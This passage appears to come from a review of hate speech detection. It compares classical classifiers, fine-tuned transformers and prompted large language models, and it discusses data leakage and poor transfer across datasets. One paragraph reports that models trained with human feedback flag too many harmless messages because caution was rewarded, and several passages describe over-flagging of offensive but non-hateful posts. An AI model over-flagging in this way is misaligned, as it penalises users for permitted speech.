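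Merging datasets also lets a classifier score higher by recognising which dataset a post came from. About 83% of the posts from the 2017 dataset are positive, but only 32% of Waseem and Hovy's tweets and 26% of the Impermium comments. A program that flagged all the posts from the 2017 dataset, whatever they said, and nothing else would have an F1 of 0.78. The three sources differ in topic and vocabulary, so a classifier could learn to tell them apart to some extent. We can't tell from the published scores whether any did.

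RoBERTa's accuracy was 91.5% on the merged set and averaged 91.8% on the three separate sets, weighted by size. These figures don't support the researchers' belief that training on the merged data made the models more robust.

The published F1 scores on Waseem and Hovy's tweets, 0.897 for RoBERTa and 0.887 for a random forest, are apparently for the clean class, since they are too high for the hateful class given the models' accuracies. Working back from the published figures gives an F1 for hateful tweets of about 0.78 for RoBERTa and 0.71 for the random forest. The transformer was therefore further ahead at finding abuse than the published scores suggest.

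### A larger lead with less data

Abusaqer and colleagues repeated their tests on each of the three original datasets and on three larger collections they based on data from many sources. The table shows accuracy, and the network column gives the best result from a convolutional or recurrent network in each row.

| Data | Posts | SVM | Best network | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impermium comments | 6,594 | 82.1% | 84.0% | 89.3% |
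| Waseem and Hovy's tweets | 16,672 | 83.0% | 81.8% | 85.9% |
| 2017 Twitter dataset | 24,783 | 95.4% | 94.9% | 96.5% |
| Balanced, cleaned text | 160,500 | 83.5% | 82.9% | 86.5% |
| Balanced, original text | 267,388 | 88.7% | 85.7% | 91.9% |
| Unbalanced, cleaned text | 451,709 | 88.3% | 88.0% | 90.7% |

RoBERTa beat the SVM by 7 points on the smallest dataset and by 1 to 3 points on all the others. The F1 gap on the Impermium comments was even larger, with RoBERTa scoring 0.80, the best recurrent network 0.68 and the SVM 0.56. One would expect the largest gain on the smallest dataset if pretraining makes up for a lack of labelled messages.

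Dataset size may not be the whole explanation. The Impermium dataset covers insults in comments from several websites, while the two small Twitter datasets come from keyword searches, which make single words unusually informative. A fairer test would train every method on smaller and smaller parts of one dataset.

### The cost of cleaning text

Older detectors often worked on cleaned text. Abusaqer and colleagues followed a typical cleaning procedure. They removed links, usernames, many common words and most symbols, lowercased the text, and replaced emoji and numbers with words. They then reran the tests on the merged data.

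| Method | F1, original text | F1, cleaned text |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.926 | 0.908 |
| BERT | 0.926 | 0.909 |
| SVM | 0.895 | 0.896 |
| Bidirectional GRU | 0.882 | 0.883 |
| LSTM with word2vec | 0.878 | 0.843 |

Cleaning made almost no difference to the SVM's score but reduced RoBERTa's lead over it from 0.031 to 0.012. This may be because transformers are pretrained on complete sentences, and a sentence without its small words is unlike most of that text. Another possibility is that cleaning removed clues to which dataset a post came from, such as leftover web code, that the transformers had relied on more than the SVM did.

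Abusaqer and colleagues also conclude that a balanced collection of moderate size works better than a larger one. But they tested each model on posts from the collection it was trained on, and the collections differ in difficulty and in the share of hateful posts. Only their comparison of the same 48,049 posts before and after cleaning isolates a single change.

### The MetaHate comparison

A larger comparison from the same year used MetaHate, which combines 36 datasets with 1.2 million comments, about 21% of them labelled as hate speech. Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi (2025), in *Advancing Hate Speech Detection with Transformers*, trained ten transformers, a CNN and an SVM. Some of the results were:

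| Method | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ELECTRA | 0.898 | 89.5% |
| DistilBERT | 0.894 | 89.1% |
| RoBERTa | 0.891 | 88.6% |
| BERT | 0.881 | 88.8% |
| CNN | 0.842 | 86.1% |
| SVM with TF-IDF | 0.838 | 84.7% |
| GPT-2 | 0.650 | 61.5% |

ELECTRA differs from BERT in its pretraining. A small network replaces some of the tokens in a text, and ELECTRA is trained to identify the replacements. It therefore learns from every token, while BERT learns only from the hidden ones.

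The F1 scores are averages weighted by class size, so they mostly reflect performance on the clean comments. Of the 110,117 test comments, ELECTRA correctly flagged 19,882 as hate speech, missed 3,393 and wrongly flagged 8,215 that did not have the label "hate". For hate speech alone, its precision was 0.71, its recall 0.85 and its F1 0.77.

ELECTRA made about a third fewer errors than the SVM. Its 0.056 lead over the CNN is harder to interpret because Chapagain and colleagues trained the CNN for one pass through the data and the transformers for four. The SVM worked on text without stopwords, but Abusaqer and colleagues' results suggest that removing them matters little for an SVM.

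GPT-2 classified only 61.5% of the comments correctly, while a model that flagged nothing would have been right on 79%, so its result probably reflects a failure in training. The differences among the better transformers are small. ELECTRA's AUC of 0.953 was slightly below those of RoBERTa and XLNet.

Chapagain and colleagues also found errors like those of older detectors. ELECTRA wrongly flagged some sarcastic remarks and exaggerated threats made as jokes, and it missed some aggressive messages with no obvious sign of hate.

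### What the extra accuracy costs

A linear classifier with TF-IDF needs about one multiplication per word. BERT uses roughly 85 million of its parameters for every token, so a message of 30 tokens takes about 2.5 billion multiplications. The number of attention weights also grows with the square of the message's length. A graphics processor can do this in a fraction of a second, but the total computation is large for a site with millions of comments a day.

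The SVM in the 38-model comparison takes more computation than a linear one because it compares each new message with many stored training messages, and it slows down as the training set grows. Logistic regression does not make these comparisons and scored nearly as well, with an F1 of 0.890 against the SVM's 0.895.

A site can save memory and computing time by using a smaller transformer. DistilBERT is 40% smaller than BERT because its developers trained a network with fewer layers to imitate the original. Its F1 on the merged posts was within 0.001 of BERT's, and it did better than BERT on MetaHate. ALBERT saves memory by using the same parameters in every layer, but it still has to run all the layers, so it saves much less time. Its F1 on the merged posts was 0.920.

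Abusaqer and colleagues argue that well-tuned older methods often balance accuracy and computing demands better. They ran their tests on two powerful graphics processors but published no training or running times, so a site would have to measure how much more computing time the additional 0.03 in F1 requires.

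## What changes when a large language model is given the policy to apply?

To change what a fine-tuned classifier flags, a site has to label new messages and train the classifier again. With a large language model, the site can instead send a written policy together with a message, and the model returns a label, often with reasons. This makes rules much quicker to change, but the model doesn't always follow the policy, and small changes in wording can shift the results. On the same test sets, prompted models have mostly scored lower than models fine-tuned on labelled messages.

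### From a prompt to a label

A large language model is a transformer that continues a text. Its developers first train it to predict each token from the tokens before it, then train it further to follow instructions. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) writes the input for moderation as

q = instruction + policy + content

where the plus signs mean joining the texts end to end. If the instruction asks for "yes" or "no", the model calculates a score for each of these words as the next token. Softmax turns the two scores into probabilities, and the site compares the probability of "yes", or P(yes), with a threshold. Self-attention connects the words of the message with the words of the policy, so a new policy can change the probability even though the network's parameters stay the same.

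The model can also write out reasons for its label. Only reasons written before the label can affect it, because the model predicts the label from the text that precedes it. Wherever they appear, the reasons are not a reliable record of how the model reached its answer. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) therefore treats them as the criteria a model states, which may not be what caused its decision.

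### One message under two policies

Suppose someone posts "Accountants are idiots". One site prohibits insults against any person or group, while another prohibits only insults based on race, religion, sex or disability. Both ask the same model whether the message breaks their policy, and it calculates these scores:

| Policy | Score for "yes" | Score for "no" | P(yes) | Label at a threshold of 0.5 |
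|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any insult | 3.0 | 0.5 | 0.92 | Violation |
| Insults based on four listed traits | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.14 | No violation |

If the other site later adds "occupation" to its list, the model should start flagging the message. A fine-tuned BERT would first need labelled examples of insults about people's jobs.

Changing the policy in the prompt may not change the model's output. The model's training text contained many discussions of insults and hate speech, and the associations it learned from them can outweigh the policy.

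### Prompting, fine-tuning and policy-following classifiers

Developers can use a large language model for this task in several ways:

- Zero-shot prompting provides an instruction, and often a policy, but no labelled examples.
- Few-shot prompting adds some labelled messages to the prompt. The model's parameters don't change.
- Fine-tuning adjusts the parameters using many labelled messages, as with BERT.
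- A policy-following classifier is a model whose developers have fine-tuned it to apply whatever policy a site supplies.

Few-shot prompts can become very long. In one experiment, *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) used ten labelled posts for each prohibited category, plus ten harmless posts for contrast. Many of the posts contained several images, so the researchers had to shorten the policy to its list of labels. They also divided the categories into groups and ran the model once per group. If a post was flagged in several runs, they used the most severe category as the final label.

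It isn't clear that including examples in the prompt helps. *From Specialization to Generalization* reports that no few-shot prompt tried in the study matched the zero-shot prompt. By contrast, *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline*, a survey by Kath, Badhe and colleagues (2026), cites a 2024 study of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as evidence that a few examples can bring general models level with specialised ones.

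Meta's Llama Guard, released in 2023, was an early policy-following classifier. It is mainly meant to check what people ask a chatbot and what the chatbot answers, but Kath and colleagues note that an administrator can also give it a new rule, such as a ban on mentioning cryptocurrencies, without retraining it.

*CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) describes a smaller model of this kind, with 9 billion parameters. A model trained on a single policy could memorise which messages are violations. The developers use a method called Contradictory Example Training to make the model interpret the policy instead. Judging by the name, the same message appears with policies that require opposite labels, so memorising one label per message wouldn't work. CoPE matched or beat frontier models in seven areas of harm at about 1% of their size. The developers also designed a way to build training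 sets without ambiguous cases. If their test messages were equally clear-cut, the result is weaker evidence of how well CoPE handles borderline posts.

### How much does the wording of a definition matter?

Melis and colleagues collected 20 definitions of hate speech, broke them down into 14 elements, and recombined most of those elements into new definitions for prompts. For example, one element is the list of protected traits, and another is a statement that hate speech can be implicit.

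They tested the definitions on three models: Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and Flan-T5-XL. The messages came from HateCheck, from a collection of deliberately difficult examples called Learning from the Worst, and from a set of real social media posts called Measuring Hate Speech. Each test used 3,901 messages, 68% of them hateful. The table gives macro-F1 scores, and its last column covers all the definitions, including the dataset's own.

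| Test set | Model | No definition | Dataset's own definition | Lowest and highest with a definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateCheck | Llama-3 | 0.848 | 0.767 | 0.760–0.801 |
| HateCheck | Mistral | 0.786 | 0.751 | 0.739–0.817 |
| HateCheck | Flan-T5 | 0.722 | 0.760 | 0.744–0.763 |
| Learning from the Worst | Llama-3 | 0.721 | 0.739 | 0.718–0.742 |
| Learning from the Worst | Mistral | 0.561 | 0.538 | 0.530–0.622 |
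| Learning from the Worst | Flan-T5 | 0.610 | 0.624 | 0.623–0.642 |
| Measuring Hate Speech | Llama-3 | 0.759 | 0.742 | 0.691–0.747 |
| Measuring Hate Speech | Mistral | 0.791 | 0.771 | 0.756–0.782 |
| Measuring Hate Speech | Flan-T5 | 0.742 | 0.748 | 0.743–0.755 |

Giving a model the dataset's own definition worked better than giving it none in only four of the nine comparisons. Flan-T5 did better with every definition than with none. Llama-3 scored highest on HateCheck without a definition. Melis and colleagues think this may be because its training text included the test sentences.

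Prompt wording made the most difference for Mistral on Learning from the Worst, where a single sentence changed the score from 0.530 to 0.622. Both prompts listed the traits that count and described the possible consequences of hate speech. The weaker prompt added that attacks on someone's personality, ideas or opinions are not hate speech, and the better one added that hate speech can be implicit. Mistral tended to miss hate speech, so the sentence that led it to flag more messages improved its score, and the list of exceptions lowered it. On HateCheck, the exceptions reduced Mistral's error rate on harmless sentences that resemble hate speech from 34.8% to 23.3%, but increased its error rate on some kinds of hateful sentences.

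Text outside the definition can matter even more. Moderation prompts often assign the model a role, such as "expert content moderator". Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?*, gave four models roles based on the 16 personality types of the Myers-Briggs questionnaire and asked them whether messages were hate speech. The messages included 20,620 hateful or merely offensive tweets from the 2017 Twitter dataset.

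With the type ESFP, Qwen2.5-7B scored "yes" higher than "no" for every tweet, so it classified all of them as hate speech. With ENFP, which differs by one letter, it flagged only 37%, so the labels differed for 63% of the tweets. Other pairs of types differed much less, in one case for 8% of the tweets. Moderators are unlikely to use these roles, but the experiment shows how strongly text unrelated to the policy can affect a small model.

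### Do newer models follow the definition?

Wang and Song tested four more recent Chinese models on September 24 and 25, 2026: DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash. All did well on HateCheck, with balanced accuracy (also called macro-recall) between 0.953 and 0.966.

Wang and Song then looked at 421 sentence patterns that HateCheck repeats for seven groups, such as women, Muslims and immigrants. Hy4 missed hateful sentences about women more often than otherwise identical sentences about the other six groups, by 8.3 percentage points, and DeepSeek did so by 4.4 points. To see whether the models lacked a clear rule, they added HateCheck's definition, which lists sex as a protected trait. The gaps shrank to 6.7 and 2.6 points, but chance could explain both changes. Hy4 still often described hostility towards women as personal dislike.

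The definition had a clearer effect on sentences about immigrants. It mentions national or ethnic origin, but not immigration status. With the definition in the prompt, Hy4's gap for immigrants grew from 2.9 to 6.7 points. The model missed 13 sentences it had previously flagged, on the grounds that "immigrants are not listed among the protected groups in the provided definition". HateCheck counts these as errors because its labels treat immigrants as a protected group, but Hy4 arguably applied the definition correctly as written. A site that writes its own policy would therefore have to test for accidental omissions in the policy as well as rules the model fails to apply.

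### Prompted models against fine-tuned ones

*From Specialization to Generalization* compares prompted and fine-tuned models on 17 tasks, 15 of which involve classifying messages. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, received only a prompt. The researchers tested Qwen3-4B, a model from Alibaba with 4 billion parameters, first with a prompt and then after fine-tuning it on about 650,000 examples from 36 datasets. These are some of the results, mostly in macro-F1:

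| Task | GPT-5-mini, prompted | Qwen3-4B, prompted | Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned | Best published result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval 2020: offensive or not | 0.897 | 0.808 | 0.928 | 0.920 (RoBERTa) |
| HASOC 2019: hateful or offensive, or neither | 0.727 | 0.715 | 0.767 | 0.795 (RoBERTa) |
| AMI 2018: misogynistic or not | 0.709 | 0.598 | 0.810 | 0.710 (BERT) |
| HatEval 2019: hateful or not | 0.668 | 0.581 | 0.568 | 0.708 (Flan-UL2) |
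| HateXplain: hateful, offensive or normal | 0.408 | 0.468 | 0.695 | 0.699 (BERT) |
| Average of all 17 tasks | 0.553 | 0.504 | 0.703 | 0.685 |

GPT-5-mini beat the best published result on three of the 17 tasks. On 12 of the classification tasks, the best published result came from a BERT-type model or a combination of several. The BERT-type models averaged 0.66 on those 12 tasks, and GPT-5-mini averaged 0.58.

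However, the best published results come from many attempts by different teams, and some of the winning systems combined several models. GPT-5-mini received the same plain style of prompt for every task, and OpenAI's larger models might have done better.

The prompts also contained only the names of the categories, because many datasets don't publish their definitions or guidelines. Nothing in the prompts showed GPT-5-mini how the annotators of HateXplain distinguished "hateful" from "offensive", whereas a fine-tuned model could learn this from thousands of examples. This probably explains why GPT-5-mini came close to RoBERTa on the broad question of whether a tweet is offensive but did badly on HateXplain.

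Another experiment supports this explanation. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B again, each time leaving out the dataset on which they then tested it. It averaged 0.564, compared with 0.504 for prompting alone and 0.703 when fine-tuned on all the datasets. Most of the benefit of fine-tuning therefore came from examples of the same labels the model had to predict, although a few of the tasks had no equivalent in the other datasets.

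HatEval was an exception. Fine-tuning lowered Qwen3-4B's score there from 0.581 to 0.568, while GPT-5-mini scored 0.668. Caselli and colleagues reported only 0.516 for HateBERT after fine-tuning it on the HatEval tweets. HatEval's training tweets seem to be a poor guide to its test set, which would give an advantage to a model that hasn't learned from them.

Model size mattered too. After the same fine-tuning, the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 averaged 0.717, only slightly more than the 4-billion version. The 0.6-billion version averaged 0.294, partly because it often failed to answer in the required format.

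### Different models, different scores

Two sites with the same policy may get different results if they use different models. *xList-Hate* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that large language models do not share a single, stable notion of hate speech.

Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, measured such differences for seven systems. The four general models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large 24.11 and DeepSeek V3. The others were Perspective API and the ready-made moderation services of OpenAI (omni-moderation-latest) and Mistral (based on Mistral 8B 24.10). The researchers generated 958,500 hostile sentences by combining 125 groups with standard insults and calls to action. They gave the general models no definition, to see what each treated as hate speech by default.

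The average score for the hostile sentences ranged from 0.514 for Perspective API to 0.943 for Mistral's moderation service. The systems disagreed more about some groups than others. The table shows average scores for two of them, based on the same set of hostile phrases:

| System | "Woke people" | Christians |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral's moderation service | 0.943 | 0.970 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.646 | 0.711 |
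| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.538 | 0.642 |
| Perspective API | 0.508 | 0.588 |
| GPT-4o | 0.464 | 0.588 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.417 | 0.814 |

OpenAI's service scored the same phrases almost twice as high when they were about Christians. This would make sense under a policy that protects religious groups but not political ones. Mistral's service made almost no distinction.

Some of these differences only reflect different scoring scales. Fasching and Lelkes estimate that OpenAI's service flags a sentence at a score of about 0.40, and Mistral's at 0.629, so a score of 0.5 leads to opposite decisions in the two systems. Perspective API scores toxicity, not hate speech. The average scores alone don't show how often the systems would disagree on whether to flag a sentence.

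Other gaps are too wide for differences of scale to explain. The researchers also generated sentences praising each group, and those about "alt-right members" scored an average of 0.957 in Mistral's service and 0.000 in GPT-4o. Mistral's service apparently based its scores on the name of the group, while GPT-4o based them on what the sentence said about it.

A model can label the same comment differently each time it runs, because many programs choose the next token partly at random. *Digital Guardians* (2025), which tested GPT-4 and two moderation services on comments from German newspapers, warns that this can happen with most of the systems. Its BERT-based classifier always gave the same result on the same hardware. Setting the temperature, which controls the randomness, to 0 reduces the problem, and Wang and Song did this for their tests.

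Models can agree and still be wrong. In Wang and Song's tests, all four models misclassified the same 26 HateCheck sentences. If their errors had been independent, they would have shared only about three. Twenty-four of the 26 sentences, such as "You are human garbage", attacked an individual or an unprotected group. The models called these hate speech, but under HateCheck's definition they are only abusive.

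### Models that flag too little or too much

The way developers train a model to follow instructions seems to affect which kind of error it makes. Kath and colleagues report that Zhang, Hangya and Fraser (2025) compared two types of model. Flan-T5 and OPT-IML, which had learned from collections of tasks with written instructions, flagged too few abusive messages. Llama-2-Chat and GPT-3.5 had also learned from human feedback, meaning that developers trained them to produce more of the kinds of answers people rated highly. These two models flagged too many messages. The pattern held across several datasets and prompts.

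Zhang and colleagues suggest a different cause for each error. Most examples in the abuse-related tasks used to train Flan-T5 and OPT-IML were harmless, so these models may have learned to expect harmless messages. The feedback used to train Llama-2-Chat and GPT-3.5 rewarded caution, and calling a doubtful message abusive is the cautious answer. Both explanations are plausible, but the models also differ in size and training text, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of feedback.

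Melis and colleagues' results partly fit the pattern. Flan-T5-XL missed hate speech more often than it flagged harmless messages, while Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a later relative of Llama-2-Chat, often flagged harmless messages. Adding a definition made Llama-3 miss less hate speech but flag more harmless messages.

The 2017 tweets in Yuan and colleagues' study are an extreme case of over-flagging. With most of the personality types, most of the models' labels differed from the annotators' on more than 70% of the tweets. Only 7% of the tweets were hateful, so missed hate speech can account for at most 7 percentage points of this disagreement. The other errors were tweets that were offensive but not hateful, which the models labelled as hate speech. The prompt gave no definition, and a model could not be expected to guess how the annotators distinguished the two categories.

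If the model provides usable scores, a site can correct a general bias by moving its threshold. This doesn't work for errors that affect some groups more than others, because a threshold that is right for one group will be wrong for another.

### What it costs to process every post

BERT needs about 2.5 billion multiplications for a message of 30 tokens. A model the size of CoPE has 9 billion parameters and must process the policy as well as the message. If the policy has 500 tokens, the same message takes about 530 × 9 billion, or 4.8 trillion, multiplications, roughly 1,900 times as many as BERT needs.

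Most of this work is processing the policy, which is the same for every message. If the policy comes before the message, and the model predicts each token only from earlier ones, the message can't affect the calculations for the policy. The site can do those calculations once, store the resulting keys and values, and reuse them. That leaves about 270 billion multiplications per message, around 100 times as many as BERT needs.

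Asking the model to write out its reasons adds further delay, because it produces one token at a time and each token requires another pass through the network. A one-word label takes a single pass, while an explanation of 100 tokens takes 100 passes, one after another.

A model's size also limits where it can run. CoPE fits on a single consumer graphics card, so a small site could run it on its own hardware. The largest models need far more equipment, so most sites would have to pay another company for each request.

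### Sending only the uncertain posts to a large model

Kath and colleagues write that checking every post with a large model is often too slow and expensive for big platforms. They recommend using a small, fast classifier for most posts and a large model only for the hard cases. The small classifier can use two thresholds, as Pavlopoulos and colleagues' GRU did, but send posts that score between them to the large model instead of to moderators.

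Suppose the small classifier uses one unit of computation per message and the large model uses 100. If the small classifier sends 5% of messages to the large model, the average is 1 + 0.05 × 100 = 6 units per message, compared with 100 if the large model processed every message.

The large model can't catch abuse that the small classifier has already accepted. Of the 10,000 comments in the first section, 600 are abusive. If the small classifier accepts 9,000 comments and 60 of those are abusive, the whole system can find at most 540 of the 600, or 90%, however good the large model is. Smokey's first step, which removed friendly messages, had the same drawback. Sarcasm and coded insults are especially likely to be missed this way, because they often contain nothing a simple classifier would score as suspicious.

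The uncertain posts may also be difficult for the large model. People probably disagree about many of them, and *Unveiling the Capabilities of Large Language Models in Detecting Offensive Language* (2025) tested several models at different levels of annotator agreement and found that disputed messages are difficult for them too.

The large model can in turn pass its doubtful cases to a moderator, but this helps only if its confidence tends to be lower when it is wrong. Wang and Song asked each of their four models to state its confidence between 0 and 1. The AUC for separating correct answers from wrong ones by confidence was 0.925 for GLM-5.3-Flash and 0.904 for DeepSeek Flash, so a moderator who checked their least confident answers would find many of the errors. For MiniMax M3.1 Flash it was 0.778, and 84% of its errors had a confidence of at least 0.9. This check would not remove the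 gap for women either, because the models were about as confident in their errors about women as in those about other groups.

Public information about how platforms use such systems is limited. A survey by Kath, who works at Google, and colleagues describes selective use of large models as typical, but this is a general statement, not a platform's report on its own traffic. Companies that sell moderation services also disclose little. Fasching and Lelkes had to estimate the thresholds of OpenAI's and Mistral's services from their output because the documentation doesn't explain how the companies set them.

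### Labels and features from large models

A site can also use a large model just once, to label training data for a small classifier. The classifier then runs on every post at its usual cost.

The clearest result that Kath and colleagues cite comes from a related task, detecting media bias. Horych and colleagues (2025) had three large language models label sentences for bias and took the majority vote, which gave them 48,330 labelled examples. Classifiers trained on these labels did about as well as classifiers trained on expert labels. They also outperformed the individual language models that had provided the labels, by 5% to 9% on a measure of agreement with the correct answers. This is possible because the models' random errors partly cancel out in the vote and over many training examples.

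When several language models label data by majority vote, the vote doesn't correct errors they all make. If they all treat personal insults as hate speech, as Wang and Song's four models did, the majority label will too, and a small classifier trained on those labels will learn the same error. A team that plans to label data this way would need a sample with human labels to detect such errors.

Large models can also write the training messages. Hartvigsen and colleagues (2022) used GPT-3 to generate 274,000 toxic and harmless statements about demographic groups. According to Kath and colleagues, classifiers fine-tuned on these statements became better at recognising abuse without explicit insults, a type of abuse that is rare in most datasets. People still had to check samples of the statements, because GPT-3 did not always produce the requested kind. Some newer models refuse to write abusive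 text, which can leave gaps in the data.

*Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models* (Labadie-Tamayo, Slijepčević and colleagues, 2025) uses a large model to calculate features instead. Social scientists drew up a list of adjectives that describe hate speech and replies to it. For each message, the language model estimates how well every adjective fits, and a small classifier learns from labelled messages how much weight to give each adjective. Spertus's hand-written features worked in a similar way.

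The method averaged a macro-F1 of 0.69 across five datasets and beat the most recent published results on four of them. A moderator can see which adjectives led to a decision, and these are directly part of the calculation, unlike reasons that a model writes after its label. However, the method doesn't reduce the cost, because the large model still has to process every message.

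## Do test scores hold for new authors, platforms and years?

Test scores usually fell when the messages came from other authors, datasets or years, often by much more than the difference between methods. Nearly all the scores so far come from test messages that researchers collected and labelled together with the training messages. In a few cases, even those scores were too high because the test answers had leaked into the training.

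### Two leaks in the leading results

In *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think* (2019), Arango, Pérez and Poblete re-examined the two best published results on Waseem and Hovy's tweets. One was the invalid F1 of 0.93, mentioned earlier, from Badjatiya and colleagues' LSTM with boosted trees. The other was an F1 of 0.94 from a bidirectional LSTM that Agrawal and Awekar published in 2018. Arango and colleagues reproduced both scores with the original code, then corrected an error in each.

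Agrawal and Awekar wanted more hateful examples, so they put three copies of every hateful tweet in the dataset. They did this before dividing it into training and test sets. Suppose that a developer does the same with ten messages, two of which are insults ("You absolute turnip" and "Go away, you bore"). With three copies of each insult she has 14 messages, and she picks four of them for testing. Consider a program that flags a message only if it is identical to an insult in the training set:

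| Order of steps | Training set | Test set | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy, then split | 2 × "turnip", 2 × "bore", 6 harmless | 1 × "turnip", 1 × "bore", 2 harmless | 1.0 |
| Split, then copy | 3 × "bore", 5 harmless | 1 × "turnip", 3 harmless | 0 |

The program has learned nothing about insults in either case, but the first order gives it a perfect score.

Arango and colleagues calculate that if each hateful tweet appears three times and 15% of the data is used for testing, 38% of the hateful tweets will have copies in both the training and test sets. They conclude that a classifier that only memorised its training data would find 38% of the hateful test tweets. It would actually find about 98%, because a hateful test tweet has no copy in the training set only if both its other copies also landed in the test set, and the chance of this is 0.15², or about 2%.

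The error in Badjatiya and colleagues' method is less obvious. They kept the test tweets out of the boosted trees' training data but not out of the LSTM's, so the word vectors already reflected the test labels. If "turnip" occurs in only one tweet, labelled "sexist", training the LSTM moves the vector for "turnip" towards those of other words from sexist tweets. When that tweet is then used for testing, the average of its word vectors partly reflects its label. The fix is to train a new LSTM in each round, using only the nine training parts.

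With both errors corrected, F1 fell most for the hateful classes:

| Class | LSTM with boosted trees, before | After | Bidirectional LSTM, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.961 | 0.881 | 0.934 | 0.883 |
| Racist | 0.940 | 0.702 | 0.954 | 0.750 |
| Sexist | 0.893 | 0.609 | 0.946 | 0.755 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.931 | 0.731 | 0.945 | 0.796 |

The corrected F1 of the LSTM with boosted trees is about 0.81, weighted by class size. The support vector machine in Badjatiya and colleagues' own comparison scored 0.816 on a slightly larger version of the tweets, so the neural method's apparent lead came entirely from the leak.

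### Two users and most of the hateful tweets

Even the corrected scores depend on who wrote the tweets. In the version that Arango and colleagues downloaded, one user had written 44% of the sexist tweets and another had written 96% of the racist ones. They calculated that a program that recognised only these two users and called everyone else's tweets harmless would have an F1 of 0.87, higher than either network's corrected score.

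To remove this shortcut, they divided the data three times so that no user's tweets were in both the training set and the test set, and they merged "racist" and "sexist" into one hateful class. The LSTM with boosted trees then found 15% of the hateful tweets and had an average macro-F1 of 0.439. The bidirectional LSTM found 3.5%, with a macro-F1 of 0.349. A classifier that flagged nothing would have had a macro-F1 of about 0.32 on these test sets.

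This is a harder test than an ordinary change of authors. Because there are so few prolific users, moving one to the test set also moves a topic there. In one of the three divisions, nearly all the hateful test tweets came from a single person. The networks probably failed on new topics as much as on new authors, and these data can't separate the two effects.

Arango and colleagues then built a training set with a wider range of authors. They kept at most 250 tweets per user in each class and added the 1,430 hateful tweets from the 2017 Twitter dataset. They tested the models on 9,000 of the HatEval tweets about women and migrants. The F1 for hateful tweets rose from 0.21 to 0.53 for the LSTM with boosted trees and from 0.22 to 0.62 for the bidirectional LSTM.

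They take this as evidence that a better spread of authors helps, but much of the improvement came from flagging more tweets. Flagging all 9,000 would have given an F1 of 0.59. Macro-recall, which is 0.5 for any program that guesses, fell from 0.542 to 0.534 for the first network and rose from 0.533 to 0.599 for the second, so only the second became better at telling hateful tweets from others. The networks also had a new shortcut, since half of the hateful training tweets, but none of the harmless ones, now came from the 2017 dataset.

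### "Football" as evidence of sexism

A random sample contains very little abuse, so most researchers search for it. If they search by topic, the topic predicts the label in the resulting dataset. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, measured how much detectors benefit from this. They used fastText, a linear classifier that averages word vectors, on six datasets and reduced the labels to abusive and not abusive.

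They expected lower scores on datasets with more implicit abuse. To estimate how much of the abuse was explicit, they counted the abusive messages that contained a word from a lexicon. The last column of the table shows the average score of five classifiers, each trained on one of the other datasets.

| Dataset | Abusive messages with a listed word | F1, trained on the same dataset | F1, trained on another |
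|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw's Wikipedia comments | 77% | 0.882 | 0.684 |
| Tweets from Founta and colleagues | 76% | 0.873 | 0.683 |
| Razavi and colleagues | 65% | 0.833 | 0.623 |
| Warner and Hirschberg | 51% | 0.718 | 0.615 |
| Waseem and Hovy | 44% | 0.805 | 0.616 |
| Facebook posts from Kumar and colleagues | 33% | 0.704 | 0.585 |

Waseem and Hovy's tweets are the exception. More than half of the abusive ones contain no listed word, yet the classifier did well because the words most typical of abuse in that dataset include "commentator", "football", "announcer" and "sport". Many of the tweets complain about women who comment on football. In the tweets from Founta and colleagues, who started from a nearly random sample, the words most typical of abuse are mostly swear words.

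Wiegand and colleagues trained a classifier on Waseem and Hovy's data and ran it on 500 other tweets that contained "football" or "sport". It flagged 70% of them as abusive, although at most 5% were, so at least 13 of every 14 flags were false alarms.

They also removed 25 topic words from the dataset and repeated the original test, which lowered F1 from 0.805 to 0.747. Removing the 17 search terms that Waseem and Hovy had used lowered it to 0.763. Both drops are minimum estimates of the bias, since the researchers looked for topic words only among the 100 words most typical of abuse.

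The three datasets with the most natural samples, in the top rows of the table, also transferred best to one another. A classifier trained on the tweets in Founta and colleagues' dataset had an F1 of 0.847 on the Wikipedia comments, only 0.035 below one trained on those comments. The sampling may explain this, but these datasets also have the most explicit abuse, and swear words mean much the same on Twitter as on Wikipedia.

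### Training on one dataset and testing on another

A detector can score low on new data because it transfers badly or because the new messages are hard to classify. A fairer measure of the loss from transfer is the gap between its score and that of a detector of the same kind trained on the new data. In Wiegand and colleagues' experiments, this gap averaged 0.17.

BERT did not avoid it. Swamy, Jamatia and Gambäck (2019), in *Studying Generalisability Across Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, fine-tuned BERT on four sets of tweets and tested each version on all four. As in the other study, there were only two classes. These are the macro-F1 scores:

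| Trained on | Tested on Waseem and Hovy | 2017 Twitter dataset | Founta and colleagues | OLID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | 0.876 | 0.530 | 0.582 | 0.598 |
| 2017 Twitter dataset | 0.693 | 0.935 | 0.916 | 0.685 |
| Founta and colleagues | 0.605 | 0.756 | 0.934 | 0.745 |
| OLID | 0.627 | 0.731 | 0.916 | 0.774 |

The loss, found by reading down a column, ranges from 0.02 to 0.41 and averages 0.18, although all the messages are English tweets. Yuan and Rizoiu (2024) also report that transfer is poor even between datasets from the same platform.

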